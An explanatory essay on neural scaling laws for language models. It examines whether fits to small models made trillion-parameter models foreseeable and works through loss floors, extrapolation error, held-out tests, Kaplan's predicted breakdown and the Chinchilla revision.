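# Extrapolating from small AI models to large ones: scaling-law forecasts and the expectation of trillion-parameter models

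## The argument that trillion-parameter models were foreseeable

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers fit these formulas to small networks, which take less computation to train, and use them to estimate how larger ones would perform. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company OpenAI, presented the best-known set for language models. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. A year later Google published a model with 1.6 trillion, the first above a trillion according to DeepLearning.AI's *Trillions of Parameters*, and by 2026 several public models had more than a trillion.

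Many people who follow the field think this growth was foreseeable because the formulas from small models already predicted what large ones would do. Some also cite this case as a reason to trust new forecasts about AI.

### Size, data, compute and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training gradually changes those numbers so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

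Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Each parameter accounts for roughly six operations per training token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* puts its training text at 300 to 400 billion tokens. The lower figure gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Researchers often measure compute in PF-days. One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days.

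Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a test text and measured in nats. A loss of 2.4 nats per token corresponds to guessing at random among about eleven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.4 to guessing among about four. No model can reach zero because text is not fully predictable, and the lowest possible loss is called the irreducible loss.

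Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with size as a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With enough training text, their fit is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Putting a few sizes into the formula gives these values:

| Parameters | log₁₀ of N | Loss (nats per token) | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 4.02 | 0.604 |
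| 10 million | 7 | 3.37 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 8 | 2.83 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2.38 | 0.376 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 1.41 | 0.148 |

Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84. Each increase of 1 in the second column (the logarithm of size) lowers the last column (the logarithm of loss) by 0.076, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On ordinary axes, the same points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. Adding 9 million parameters to a model with 1 million lowers the loss by 0.65 nats, while adding 900 million to a model with 100 million lowers it by 0.45, so returns diminish sharply even though the logarithmic plot is a straight line.

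Similar laws hold for data and compute. Loss falls even more slowly with compute, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Asterisk adds that it is difficult to say what "11% lower loss" means for how powerful a model is.

### Inside and outside the fitted range

The formula was fitted to models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Using it to estimate the loss of a 300-million-parameter model is interpolation, and any smooth curve that passes close to the measured models on both sides of that size will give nearly the same answer. Using it for a trillion-parameter model is extrapolation, to a size more than 600 times that of the largest model in the fit. No measurements constrain the curve at larger sizes, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the same formula still holds. Two formulas can agree closely across the measured range and diverge beyond it. For example, a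 power law that approaches zero and one that levels off at a floor look much alike until the loss gets near the floor.

A trillion parameters looks like a much larger extrapolation on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. The measured models span 6.3 powers of ten, and a trillion is another 2.8 beyond the largest, so on a logarithmic axis the extension is less than half as long as the measured range. On a linear axis with a trillion at the one-metre mark, every measured model would fall within the first 1.5 millimetres. The logarithmic axis is the appropriate one if equal ratios in model size have equal effects. A power law implies that they do, but whether this holds outside the measured range is uncertain.

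### The argument at its strongest

The case for foreseeability circulates in pieces, and no one writer quoted here makes all of it. Assembled, it runs as follows.

Small language models improved smoothly as they grew across six powers of ten in size, which is too long a run for a coincidence. The details of design mattered little, since making a network of fixed size deeper or wider changed its loss by only a few percent. The improvement also held across different collections of text, with the loss on books and on Wikipedia falling in parallel. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trend at the largest sizes they tested, and their formula predicted that a thousandfold increase, from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, would cut the loss from 2.30 to 1.36 nats. Then GPT-3, over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, achieved about the loss that the trend predicted. By that time it was up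 to the doubters to explain why the next step should fail. Past reductions in loss had come with new abilities, so further reductions should bring more. Anyone who took the curves seriously in 2020 should have expected trillion-parameter models and much of what they can do. The people who did were right, and their method deserves trust when they apply it to the years ahead.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay written in response to GPT-3, contains the most forceful early wording. It states, "The scaling curves still are not bending," and says it is possible and useful to "head to trillions of parameters", at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. It also looks back on how "easily predicted all of this was if you listened to the right people". Here "all of this" means the rise of deep learning up to 2020, before trillion-parameter language models existed. The essay's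 main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected decades earlier when computers would become powerful enough.

The essay as a whole is more guarded than those phrases. Gwern had suspected that the curves were already starting to bend, and was surprised that they were not. Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that such abilities would appear at this scale, and gave the same answer on what a still larger model would learn. The essay also leaves open whether other organisations would invest. Gwern noted that five months after GPT-3's release, nobody else had built a comparable model larger than 17 billion parameters.

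Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the clearest example of using the past success of extrapolation to support new forecasts. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes of the people who had foreseen the progress that "all they did was trust the trendlines". He then forecasts that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and says this conclusion "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

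Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 scaling study and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that as compute and training tasks increase, AI systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". He grants that continued progress "is not certain", but cites a "decade-long track record" in support of it, and infers that if it continues, AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years.

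### Two kinds of forecast

The argument joins two forecasts that differ in logical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher distinguished conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional ones ("Y will take place"). He held that natural science mostly makes conditional predictions, and that scientists can reach unconditional ones only by adding a statement that the conditions are met. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they know the laws of motion, where the sun, earth and moon are, and that nothing is about to disturb them.

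A scaling-law forecast is conditional because it rests on controlled runs, in which the experimenters chose each model's size, kept the kind of text and the training method much the same, and measured every model the same way. The fit implies roughly that if someone trains a trillion-parameter network of this type on enough text of this kind, its loss will be about 1.4 nats. Under a rule given by Kaplan and colleagues, a model that size needs nearly 4 trillion tokens, about 165 times their whole dataset, to avoid overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training text at the expense of performance on new text. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone will have the money, chips or desire to build such a model.

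The expectation of trillion-parameter models is an unconditional prediction that people will build them and that they will be far more capable than the models of 2020. Deriving it from the scaling law requires Popper's additional statement, in this case that some organisation will have the funds, hardware and text, and will choose to use them to build such a model. Gwern's cost estimate is some evidence for this, and Aschenbrenner examines investment separately before he judges a further hundredfold increase in compute "very likely" by the end of 2027. Small training runs cannot provide this evidence, however many there are, because it concerns budgets and decisions.

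Popper held that long-range unconditional prediction works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. An industry is none of these, so he would have allowed very little forecasting of this kind. The standard can be less strict for a forecast that comes with a probability, which needs only good evidence that its conditions will probably be met.

His related distinction between laws and trends is harder to dismiss. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a single stretch of history that can reverse when circumstances change. The growth of the largest model from year to year is a trend. The relation between size and loss is closer to a law, because anyone with the equipment can retrain the models and check. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why their formulas for that relation hold, and they warned that without one it is difficult to determine "in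 what circumstances they can be trusted".

Proponents of this argument treat the success of the loss forecasts as support for the broader expectation about what people would build and what the models could do. They then treat both as a precedent for forecasts about the future. The first step could be more than a loose analogy, because loss forecasts may affect what people build. An accurate forecast of the loss a larger model would reach may persuade funders that the model is worth paying for, making it more likely that someone trains it.

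### Five links

Between the small training runs and the full conclusion lie five claims:

1. Loss: a model with a thousand times the parameters, given enough data, reaches the loss that the formula gives.
2. Compute-optimal size: for the compute that developers will have, the lowest loss comes from a model of a trillion parameters or more, and not from a smaller model with more text.
3. Construction: somebody pays for such a model and builds it.
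4. Abilities: the lower loss brings skills that people care about, such as answering questions or writing code.
5. Timing: all this happens by a particular date.

The second link in the argument is how to spend additional compute. A developer with ten times as much can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of both, and the formula relating loss to size alone doesn't determine which is best. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the split separately and found that model size should grow about fivefold and data only twofold. That ratio made enormous models seem the natural use of a growing budget. A ratio that gave more to data would have favored smaller models, even if developers were just as confident that loss would keep falling.

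The same researchers left the question of abilities open. They compared loss to an economy's aggregate growth, which can be perfectly smooth without indicating which technologies will drive it. Later writing has tended to blur the distinction between loss and ability. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI's scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. He is using the term for a different relationship from the one in the 2020 formulas, which concern loss and show diminishing returns.

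The formulas also don't contain a date. The line in the table above would be just as straight if the first trillion-parameter model had arrived in 2040. When Amodei writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer", the timing must come from the rate at which companies add compute. Aschenbrenner explicitly assumes that training compute grows about threefold a year and that better algorithms contribute about as much again.

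Each link can fail separately, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any one link. Someone who gives each link a nine in ten chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about six in ten. It is also risky to infer from the final outcome that every link held, because the outcome can occur even if one fails. In 2020 Gwern thought that Google was interested in sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, mostly because it hoped to use them in Google Translate. A company with that motive could build a model with more than a trillion parameters without believing the scaling hypothesis.

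## Predicting a large model's loss from small training runs

Loss is the easiest of the five links to test because the forecast is a number that can be compared directly with the finished model's loss. Researchers usually start by training a series of small models, each several times larger than the last, on the same kind of text and with the same method. They fit a curve to the final losses, then check it against held-out runs larger than any used in the fit. If the curve matches those runs, they extend it to a model size or budget at which they can afford only one training run.

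Small training runs are attractive because they use much less compute than large ones. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters then uses about as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### Kaplan's ladder

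Kaplan and colleagues trained a series of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at increasing sizes. Their text came from web pages whose links had earned at least three points on Reddit. The dataset contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million tokens for testing. A typical run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so the model went through the dataset almost six times. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

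"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" counted only the parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. With the embeddings included, models with different numbers of layers no longer fell on a single line when loss was plotted against parameter count.

The fit itself is simple. Taking logarithms of L = (N₀ / N)^a gives

log L = a log N₀ − a log N

which is a straight line in log N. Its slope gives the exponent a, which is 0.076 in Kaplan's fit, and its height gives the constant N₀, which is 8.8 × 10¹³. With those values the formula gives 2.30 nats at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.41 at a trillion, assuming unlimited training text. The AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats laws for effectively unlimited data separately from laws for limited data, and this formula belongs with the former.

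The second decimal place of that 1.41 is not very reliable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the size term twice more, as part of longer formulas that also cover the amount of text or the length of training. One fit gave N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ with the same exponent, which predicts 1.37 nats at a trillion parameters. The other gave N₀ = 6.5 × 10¹³ with an exponent of 0.077, which predicts 1.38 nats. The forecast therefore varies by about 2.5 percent depending on which of the study's fits one uses, even if the law continues to hold.

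### Adding a floor

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the loss it predicts approaches zero as the number of parameters, N, grows. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must level off before the loss reached zero, and they calculated that their formulas would have to break down at around a trillion parameters.

Later studies usually include the floor explicitly:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss. The rest, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss, which shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. A single fit has to estimate E, A and a together, and E is the hardest of the three to estimate. Small models have losses far above E, so its only visible effect is a slight curvature in the logarithmic plot. A higher E with a larger a produces nearly the same losses for these models as a lower E with a smaller a.

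Weng uses a toy simulation to examine how difficult real fits can be. Simple arithmetic is enough to examine the floor. The first curve below is Kaplan's formula, and the second is L = 1 + 1.82 × (10⁸ / N)^0.118, which has a floor of 1 nat.

| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 1 nat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.39 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.82 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.39 | 0.01 |
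| 10 billion | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 1.81 | 0.13 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.61 | 0.21 |

At the three smallest sizes, which go up to a billion parameters, the curves differ by at most 0.02 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about this much when the same model is retrained from a different random start. A researcher with one run at each of these sizes could not tell which curve was right, and the choice changes the trillion-parameter forecast by 15 percent. Even smaller models would help to separate the curves, which differ by 0.12 nats at a million parameters, but only if such tiny models follow the same law as the rest.

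Published formulas diverge in the same way. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* plots Kaplan's compute law next to the one from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which has a floor of 1.69 nats. The two laws give 2.35 and 2.34 nats at 10²¹ operations of training compute, but 1.32 and 1.80 at 10²⁶. The comparison is rough because the studies used different text, but the gap at 10²⁶ operations comes mostly from the floor.

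More training runs do not necessarily determine the loss floor. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a grid of their own training runs and estimated a floor of 1.75 nats. When they used only the lower-compute runs along the edges of the grid, the estimate rose to 2.16. A modified formula, fitted to the full grid, gave 1.14. Each Chinchilla estimate had an uncertainty of only about 0.02, but that figure measures how much the estimate would vary if the formula were right and the same kind of runs were used. It excludes the larger uncertainty that comes from the choice of formula and runs. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate is uncertain because none of their runs reached the scale where loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor.

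This uncertainty can also reverse a choice between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The design that did worse at every size they explored appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes when they fitted a separate floor for each, but not when they fitted a shared floor. They concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten, and small models don't show that flattening.

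### How errors grow with distance

Suppose the formula is right except that its exponent is off by a small amount d. If the line passes through the correct loss at the largest model in the fit, the forecast for a model k times larger will be off by a factor of k^d. With d = 0.005, the error is about 1 percent for a model 10 times larger (10^0.005 = 1.012) and 3.5 percent for one 1,000 times larger (1,000^0.005 = 1.035).

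These small percentages correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. In Kaplan's compute law the exponent is 0.050, so lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more compute, and lowering it by 3.5 percent takes about twice as much. A forecast that misses the loss by 3.5 percent is therefore off by about as much as doubling the compute would change it.

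Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe how uncertainty in the fitted constants generally affects a forecast, and illustrate this with synthetic runs. Uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast uncertain in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. Estimating the loss floor adds more uncertainty, which is tied to the other constants because an error in one shifts the estimates of the rest.

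The effect of an error also depends on which model it occurs in. With four models of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms by least squares, the forecast log loss for a trillion parameters is a weighted sum of the four measured log losses, with weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, in that order. A loss that is 1 percent too high for the largest model raises the forecast loss by 1.6 percent. The same error for the smallest model lowers it by 1.1 percent, because it makes the line steeper. Badly trained small models therefore make large ones look better than they will be. Kaplan's largest models had slightly too little text and probably overfitted a little, which would have made the forecast somewhat pessimistic.

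Lourie and colleagues found that training the small models badly is the more common danger. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million for validation, and tested the laws at 268 million. They varied the effort spent on tuning hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that a researcher chooses before training. With 4 randomly chosen configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there was still too much noise to estimate one. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

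Small models were much more sensitive to their configuration than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million parameters. A researcher who puts the same modest effort into tuning every size will therefore leave the smallest models furthest from their best loss, which, by the arithmetic above, biases the forecast toward optimism. How parameters were counted, which other researchers had debated at length, made little difference by comparison.

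This means that a law exists even at 4 million parameters, which helps anyone with a small budget. But Lourie and colleagues are cautious about long extrapolations. Their laws held up over roughly a tenfold increase in size. When they made several independent estimates, each from 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data and diverged farther from it.

### Tests on held-out runs

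GPT-3 was an early test, and its loss was close to the trend. The best-known test came three years later with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that used the same training method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

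OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows a plot in which GPT-4 sits on the line. It gives no error figure and withholds the model's size, training compute and the makeup of its data. Outsiders can see that one run landed close to the curve after a very long extrapolation, but they can't tell how close. A company also has little reason to publish a forecast that missed.

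According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, extensive tuning is not feasible for a run that large, so OpenAI first built training infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably across scales. The loss was predictable partly because of this engineering, so the result may not generalize to a less careful developer, who could train on the same text with the same compute and get a loss that differs from the forecast.

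Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published far more of their working. They trained 104 models on three datasets, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main interest was over-training, the practice of giving a model more text than would yield the lowest loss for the compute, so as to end up with a smaller model that is cheaper to run. With M for the number of training tokens per parameter, they used the formula

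L = E + (a × M^h + b × M^(−h)) × C^(−h)

In this formula, changing M changes the multiplier in front of the power law but not the exponent h. Plotting reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes should therefore give parallel lines for different values of M, and in their data it did.

They fitted the formula to five runs that together used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 100 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI work. They then used it to predict the loss of two other models. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, which took over 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. Errors were low inside and outside the fitted range. Nearly all the evidence for the formula comes from the two models left out of the fit, because a formula with four unknown constants can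 match almost any five runs closely.

Those held-out models were a slightly easier test than GPT-4 had been. Gadre and colleagues picked the sizes for their ladder after searching over 435 small models. They also discarded a group whose better-than-trend results probably came from training for more steps. The two large targets appear in the same selection plot, so it is hard to tell whether the ladder was chosen fully independently of them.

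For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen and colleagues collected results from as wide a range of model families as they could find and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from them. Estimates were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target. But results varied so much between random starts that several small models were sometimes more useful than a single large one. Including losses from partway through each run improved the estimates substantially. Families scaled differently, but often similarly enough to predict a larger model's loss from one trained model in the same family and constants borrowed from other families.

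*Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) tested scaling-law forecasts outside language modeling, on transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Researchers had fitted all earlier scaling laws for jets to every run they had. Uslu and colleagues instead fitted theirs to 136 points, none of which used more than 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, before training five larger models. The largest used 113 times the maximum compute in the fit. The predicted losses differed from the measured losses by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most.

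The order of events makes this one of the cleanest tests available, but the 1 percent figure overstates the forecast's accuracy. Measured loss fell only from 0.786 to 0.758 across the five held-out models, or 3.5 percent, so the largest error was nearly a fifth of the total improvement. The large runs also went over their data about 2.8 times, while the small ones made less than one pass. Since the study measures loss on the training data, the large models were partly scored on jets they had already seen.

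Videau and colleagues found a case where the standard formula did much worse. The Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size and another for data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This implies that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model has seen. In the measured losses, extra parameters help more when the model has seen more text. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, where setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. They fitted values of k between 0.31 and 0.45.

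They tested both versions on a grid of 134 runs with up to 4.9 billion parameters, plus three held-out runs with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters and about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. On the held-out runs, the Chinchilla formula was off by an average of 5.17 percent and the modified one by 0.70 percent. The Chinchilla formula's larger error was not apparent within the fitted range, where its average error was 0.81 percent and it accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in loss.

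Three runs is a small sample, and the modified formula's advantage is not always so large. On a second collection of over 400 runs, from another team, the two formulas had nearly the same error on the most distant models, 2.46 and 2.31 percent. In another test on that collection, Videau and colleagues held out the 112 runs with the most compute. A plain power law with a floor, fitted separately for each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, had an average error of 0.99 percent. The error was 0.60 percent for the modified formula and 2.34 percent for the Chinchilla formula. A developer who has settled on one recipe and only wants to predict the effect of more compute can apparently do well with the plain power law.

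Going from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion is a thousandfold increase in size, but most of these tests measure distance in compute. If model size grows about fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, that step takes about 13,000 times the compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, as the Chinchilla study later advised, it takes a million times the compute. The GPT-4 forecast spanned a compute range close to the lower figure. The tests that give numerical errors cover factors of about ten to a few hundred, and over that range the best methods' predictions have usually been within 1 percent of the actual loss.

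### What has to stay the same

All of these forecasts concern a larger version of the same thing. Several features of the ladder have to carry over to the large run:

- **The training text.** Zhao and Ren note that moving to a new distribution of data can change both the slope and the floor. The interaction that Videau and colleagues found was much weaker on a collection of models trained on code. A different *test* text is less of a problem, since Kaplan and colleagues found that it shifted the loss by a roughly constant amount.
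- **The architecture.** Kaplan's plot of loss against compute has a visible lump where the best model changes from one layer to two, and the researchers left one-layer models out of that fit. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage and fell behind on later ones.
- **The learning-rate schedule and tuning.** When Lourie and colleagues let the learning rate decay during training, the squared error of their forecasts fell by 98 percent. A ladder trained with one schedule is a poor guide to a large run that uses another.
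- **The unit of measurement.** The constant N₀ depends on how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, does its job. Loss per token from a model with a different tokenizer isn't comparable with Kaplan's 1.41 nats.

Some conditions are harder to write down, such as how well signals pass through the network at limited numerical precision and how noisy the optimizer's updates are. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that both affect what a model learns. Small runs may never expose a weakness of this kind. Published work often leaves out even the ordinary conditions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most omitted details needed to reproduce the result. They also warn that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's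 conclusions.

When one of these conditions fails, it shows in the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted losses. If the curve is right, residuals scatter on both sides of zero and are about as large as the variation between runs with different random starts. A sudden jump suggests that something in the setup changed, as with Kaplan's second layer. A steady drift suggests that the slope or the floor is wrong.

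The table of two curves shows an example of drift. If the curve with a floor is correct but a researcher has fitted the one without a floor, the residuals at the three smallest sizes are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01 nats, which look like noise. At 10 billion parameters the residual is 0.06 nats, three times the usual variation, and it keeps growing with size. One held-out run at ten times the size of the largest fitted model would probably have exposed the problem before anyone paid to train a trillion-parameter model.

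Residuals can also form a pattern across two dimensions. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula's errors were small in the middle of their grid but grew to several percent toward the corners, where models had far too much or far too little text for their size. The errors had opposite signs at different corners, so averaging over the whole grid partly hid them.

Even the particle-physics forecast may drift slightly. As compute grows from the second held-out model to the fifth, the prediction goes from 0.34 percent too high to 0.22 percent too low. A fit that omitted a real floor would err in this direction, and Uslu and colleagues left the floor near zero because their data were consistent with anything from 0 to about 0.2. But four runs are too few to distinguish this drift from chance.

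## The breakdown predicted near a trillion parameters

Even with an accurate loss forecast, a developer has to divide the compute budget between parameters and training text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares this choice to using a telescope, which can resolve fine detail with either a wide aperture and a short exposure or a narrow aperture and a long one. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their rule for dividing the budget, which favored parameters, made two of their own laws conflict at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ PF-days of compute.

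### Deriving the contradiction

The first law gives the loss of the best model that a developer can train with C PF-days of compute:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is the minimum compute needed to reach that loss when training in small batches. A practical run takes about twice as much compute.

The second law gives the loss when text is the only limit. Kaplan and colleagues trained one large network on subsets of their dataset and stopped each run when the loss on the test text ceased to fall. For D tokens they found

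L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

The network could reread its text as many times as that helped, so this formula should give a lower limit on the loss of a model that reads the same D tokens only once.

Comparing the two laws requires the number of tokens that the best model for each budget reads. Kaplan's rule for size is N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the exponents for size and text have to add up to 1, and the number of tokens is

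D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27

Putting this into the second law gives

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / (2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27))^0.095 = 2.12 × C^(−0.02565)

The first law, written in the same form, is L = 2.66 × C^(−0.050). It starts higher and falls about twice as fast, so the two curves must cross.

| Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the text allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
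| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1 million | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but the amount of training text limits the loss to at least 1.49. Setting the two expressions equal gives C^0.02435 = 1.255, so they cross at about 1.1 × 10⁴ PF-days. At that point the model has 1.2 trillion parameters, trains on about 250 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.67 nats.

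Kaplan's results on overfitting show the same conflict. To keep overfitting under control, the amount of training text must grow with model size as N^0.74, which works out to C^0.54, or 3.5 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. Under the rule for efficient training, the text grows by a factor of only 1.9. Large models would therefore eventually overfit even if they never read the same token twice, which makes little sense.

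### How precisely the laws locate the crossing

Kaplan and colleagues also give a slightly different formula for the tokens in an efficient run, D = 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26. This moves the crossing to about 1.1 × 10⁵ PF-days, 6 trillion parameters, 800 billion tokens and a loss of 1.49 nats. The compute is nearly ten times higher, although the two formulas differ only by a factor of two in the constant and 0.01 in the exponent. The first formula fits the rest of the study better, because calculating the tokens from the model-size rule gives a constant of 2.2 × 10¹⁰.

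The two lines meet at a narrow angle, so a small change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.050 for the compute law but derived 0.054 from their formula for learning curves, which they considered excellent agreement. If the exponent is 0.054 and the loss at 1 PF-day stays the same, the lines cross at about 3,000 PF-days and 450 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their estimates of the crossing could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

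"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, released the same year, already used compute within a factor of ten of the paper's central estimate.

### Two interpretations

Kaplan and colleagues thought the more obvious interpretation was that their laws break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing marks the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, and a model of about a trillion parameters would be close to the largest worth training. A reader in 2020 could therefore have taken the study as a reason to expect trillion-parameter models but little improvement from anything larger.

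Later the same year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported the same kind of crossing in models that generate small images. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the crossing was unavoidable because two straight lines with different slopes always meet. One of three trends had to fail: loss against compute, loss against data, or optimal model size against compute. Changing the exponent for optimal model size by 5 percent moved the crossing a long way.

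Henighan and colleagues suggested that larger models might learn so efficiently from a single pass through the data that repeated passes would bring no gain. The compute law would then bend and follow the data law, and the best balance between model size and amount of text might change. They had not trained models in the range where efficient training requires far fewer tokens than parameters, so their advice for very large models was an extrapolation.

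The conjecture that models would exhaust the information in language depends on how model size is assumed to grow with compute. If training text grew as the square root of compute, the data-limited loss would fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law. With 20 tokens per parameter, the lines would cross at around 10³⁷ PF-days, so for practical purposes they would never cross. This calculation is rough because a different rule for model size would also change the compute law. Chinchilla's loss floor of 1.69 nats is very close to Kaplan's 1.7, but the two studies used different text and tokenizers, so the match may be a coincidence.

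### Chinchilla

The trend that failed was the one for optimal size. In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a team at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size for a given budget in three ways:

- **Fixed sizes.** They trained each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
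- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. Plotted against size, the losses at each budget formed a valley, and the researchers fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the final losses and calculated the best size from it. It grew as C^0.46.

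All three exponents are far below Kaplan's 0.73. They imply that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportions, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two other datasets, one of web text and one of code. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is also close to optimal on the Pile, another public text dataset.

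DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods indicated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team therefore used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

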